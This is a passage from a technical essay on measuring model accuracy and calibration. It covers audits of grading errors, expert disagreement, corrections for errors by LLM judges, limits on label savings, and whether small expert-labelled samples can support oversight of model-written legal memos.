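Meyer and colleagues carried out this kind of audit in September 2026. They gave two models 100 TriviaQA questions, graded the answers by matching them to reference answers, and then inspected every answer marked wrong. They reversed four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Sonnet's 12, and dropped one question whose answer is disputed. In one reversed case, the reference answer gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct. The reversals and the dropped question together raised DeepSeek's accuracy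 from 86% to 90.9% and Sonnet's from 88% to 91.9%.

Each of these grading mistakes had looked like overconfidence, because the model had assigned high confidence to an answer marked wrong. But the audit could only raise the model's measured accuracy, because nobody rechecked the answers marked correct.

Automatic grading of longer text was worse. Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet check 100 biographical claims against Wikipedia, and it marked 20 as contradicted. They read all 20 and changed 15 of the labels.

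Even an authoritative database can be the wrong reference. Polat and colleagues' program flagged as errors 116 of a model's values for band gaps, a property that affects how materials conduct electricity. In 107 of those cases, the model had given the correct experimental value. The database listed values from a standard calculation known to underestimate band gaps.

### When experts disagree

Sometimes no single label is right because experts disagree. The usual practice is to calibrate to the majority vote. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that this makes a model overconfident about disputed cases.

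Suppose 70% of dermatologists would call each of 100 similar skin lesions malignant. A majority vote labels all 100 malignant, so a model fitted to those labels reports nearly 100% confidence, although 30% of dermatologists would disagree. In a simulation with one disputed group like this, temperature scaling reduced ECE against the majority labels from 0.033 to 0.011 but raised ECE against the spread of opinion from 0.063 to 0.096.

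Collecting one expert opinion per case takes less time than the usual practice of using a panel, and it gives a better target. Asking one randomly chosen dermatologist about each lesion would give about 70 "malignant" labels out of 100, which is the right average. Tao and colleagues found that fitting a temperature to one opinion per example worked as well as fitting it to the full distribution of opinions. At two hours per opinion, labeling 1,000 cases would take 2,000 hours with single opinions and 6,000 hours with panels of three.

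Tao and colleagues used real annotators' disagreements for ordinary images and sentences but simulated them for skin lesions, so their evidence is weaker for the lesions. They also treat disagreement as part of the task. That suits a legal question with no answer beyond what lawyers think, but doctors can determine by biopsy whether a lesion is malignant. If 70% of dermatologists say a lesion is malignant, the chance that they are right could be 50% or 95%, and only biopsies can show which.

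### AI judges as graders

Having another model grade the answers would remove most of the cost. A RAND report on automated grading found that in several cases a model using a single marking scheme was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the time and money. Matching experts is harder, and a grading model's mistakes don't average out as it grades more answers.

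The earlier correction for a grader's mistakes used a single error rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 that allows for different rates on right and wrong answers:

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{share the judge passes} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $q_1$ is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$ passes 60% of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%. If it passes 84%, the true accuracy is 90%. This judge's pass rate overstates accuracy for models below 75% and understates it for models above 75%.

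Estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ takes gold labels. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected accuracy there is zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. By their variance formula, correcting for the same judge's errors at 50% accuracy would take about 640 gold labels to get an interval that narrow, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Grading a random sample by hand, without the judge, would take about 385 labels. With a judge that is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, about 90 would be enough.

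The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every group of answers. They may not be, because a model's confident mistakes are probably harder to spot than its hesitant ones. Suppose the judge above rejects 70% of wrong answers overall but only 30% of the most confident wrong ones. If 5% of the confident answers are wrong, the corrected estimate of their error rate will be 1.7%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction that lets the judge's reliability vary between groups of answers, but each group then needs its own estimate of that reliability.

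### A judge no better than the model saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such correction can save. The setting is the one from the section on labelling budgets, with judge verdicts on many answers and gold labels on a random few. For the same precision,

$$\frac{\text{gold labels needed with the judge}}{\text{gold labels needed without it}} \;\ge\; 1 - \rho^2,$$

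where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. They prove that no unbiased estimate can do better, however many verdicts it uses, unless it also models how the verdicts depend on the question.

They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. Such a judge can at best halve the number of gold labels needed, because it makes at least as many mistakes as the model. If the model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge makes 50 mistakes, even a judge that caught every error would also flag 50 correct answers.

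A judge's usefulness therefore depends on the model it is grading. For a judge that is right 95% of the time on both right and wrong answers, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of the answers | Gold labels needed to match 1,000 without the judge |
|---|---|
| 50% | 190 |
| 80% | 268 |
| 95% | 552 |
| 99% | 856 |

In threshold review, the accepted answers should be about 99% accurate. On those answers, a judge that is right 95% of the time saves only about one expert label in seven.

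In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues mostly found savings below the limit. On MMLU and on a benchmark of chatbot replies, the judges cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker LLaMA-2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

The limit doesn't apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the number of gold labels needed by a factor of up to 20. The theorem also covers only random sampling and the estimation of an average, so a judge can still be good at finding errors. In the last row of the table, the judge would flag about 59 of 1,000 answers, including nine or ten of the ten wrong ones. A lawyer could read those 59 in about 120 hours. Proving that few errors remain is harder because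 it requires measuring how many the judge misses. At this error rate, finding even 50 errors would take labeling about 5,000 randomly chosen answers.

### Comparing answers can't reveal a judge's bias

Many judges compare two answers instead of grading one, and they may prefer the longer or better-formatted answer. A common remedy is to estimate this preference from the comparisons and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the comparisons don't contain the information needed to do this.

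In the standard model, the judge's choice depends on the difference between the answers' apparent quality, which is

$$\text{apparent quality} = \theta + c\,x,$$

where $\theta$ is true quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and $c$ is the bias. Adding 2 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting 2 from $c$ leaves every predicted choice the same. The judge could be biased, or the elaborate answers could really be better. Across 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of $c$ fitted equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. A method that returns a single "debiased" score has assumed the answer, usually by supposing that length and quality are unrelated.

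Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so that any difference in its verdicts must be bias. The second is to collect a few trusted labels, called anchors, and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With ten or more anchors, this test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, though they say their data can only rule out harmful approval rates above about 6%.

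Ten anchors take 20 hours to label at the law firm's rate, which makes this one of the least time-consuming uses of gold labels. Ten labels are enough to decide whether to apply a correction, but not to measure how accurate the judge is afterward. The correction considerably helped five cheap but competent judges and made no difference to the strongest, which didn't favour elaborate answers.

### Is a small gold set enough for oversight?

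The optimistic view is that a few hundred expert labels make it practical to oversee far more work than experts could read. The law firm example supports this for ordinary mistakes. If 300 audited memos contain no errors, the error rate among accepted memos is probably at most 1%, or 40 of the 4,000 memos accepted each year. If each mistake takes 20 hours to fix, fixing them all would take at most 800 hours, compared with the 8,000 hours saved.

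The pessimistic reading, that such samples are too small to rule out the rare, confident errors that do the most harm, is also correct if a single mistake can lose a case worth 10,000 hours. Even an error rate of 0.1% would then lose the firm 40,000 hours a year. To show that the rate is no higher than that, the firm would have to check 3,000 memos and find no errors. That is three-quarters of the accepted memos, so it might as well read them all.

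Self-agreement and labels from other subjects can reduce the expert labeling needed to learn to rank answers, but neither replaces fresh expert verdicts on the accepted memos. Self-agreement also can't reveal mistakes that the model always repeats.

An audit can also miss every error of one kind. Suppose a model misreads one unusual type of contract clause, and this affects one accepted memo in 500. An audit of 300 memos has a 55% chance of including none of the affected memos. The firm would then repeat the mistake in about eight memos a year, and could take the audit as evidence that nothing was wrong.

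The optimistic reading seems right for work where mistakes are limited and repairable, and the pessimistic one for the rest. The threshold formula separates the two kinds of work. If a mistake could do 100 hours of damage, the threshold is 98%, which a few hundred labels can come close to supporting. If it could do 10,000 hours of damage, the threshold is 99.98%, which would take about 15,000 checks without an error to support. Memos with that much at stake should go to a lawyer however confident the model is.
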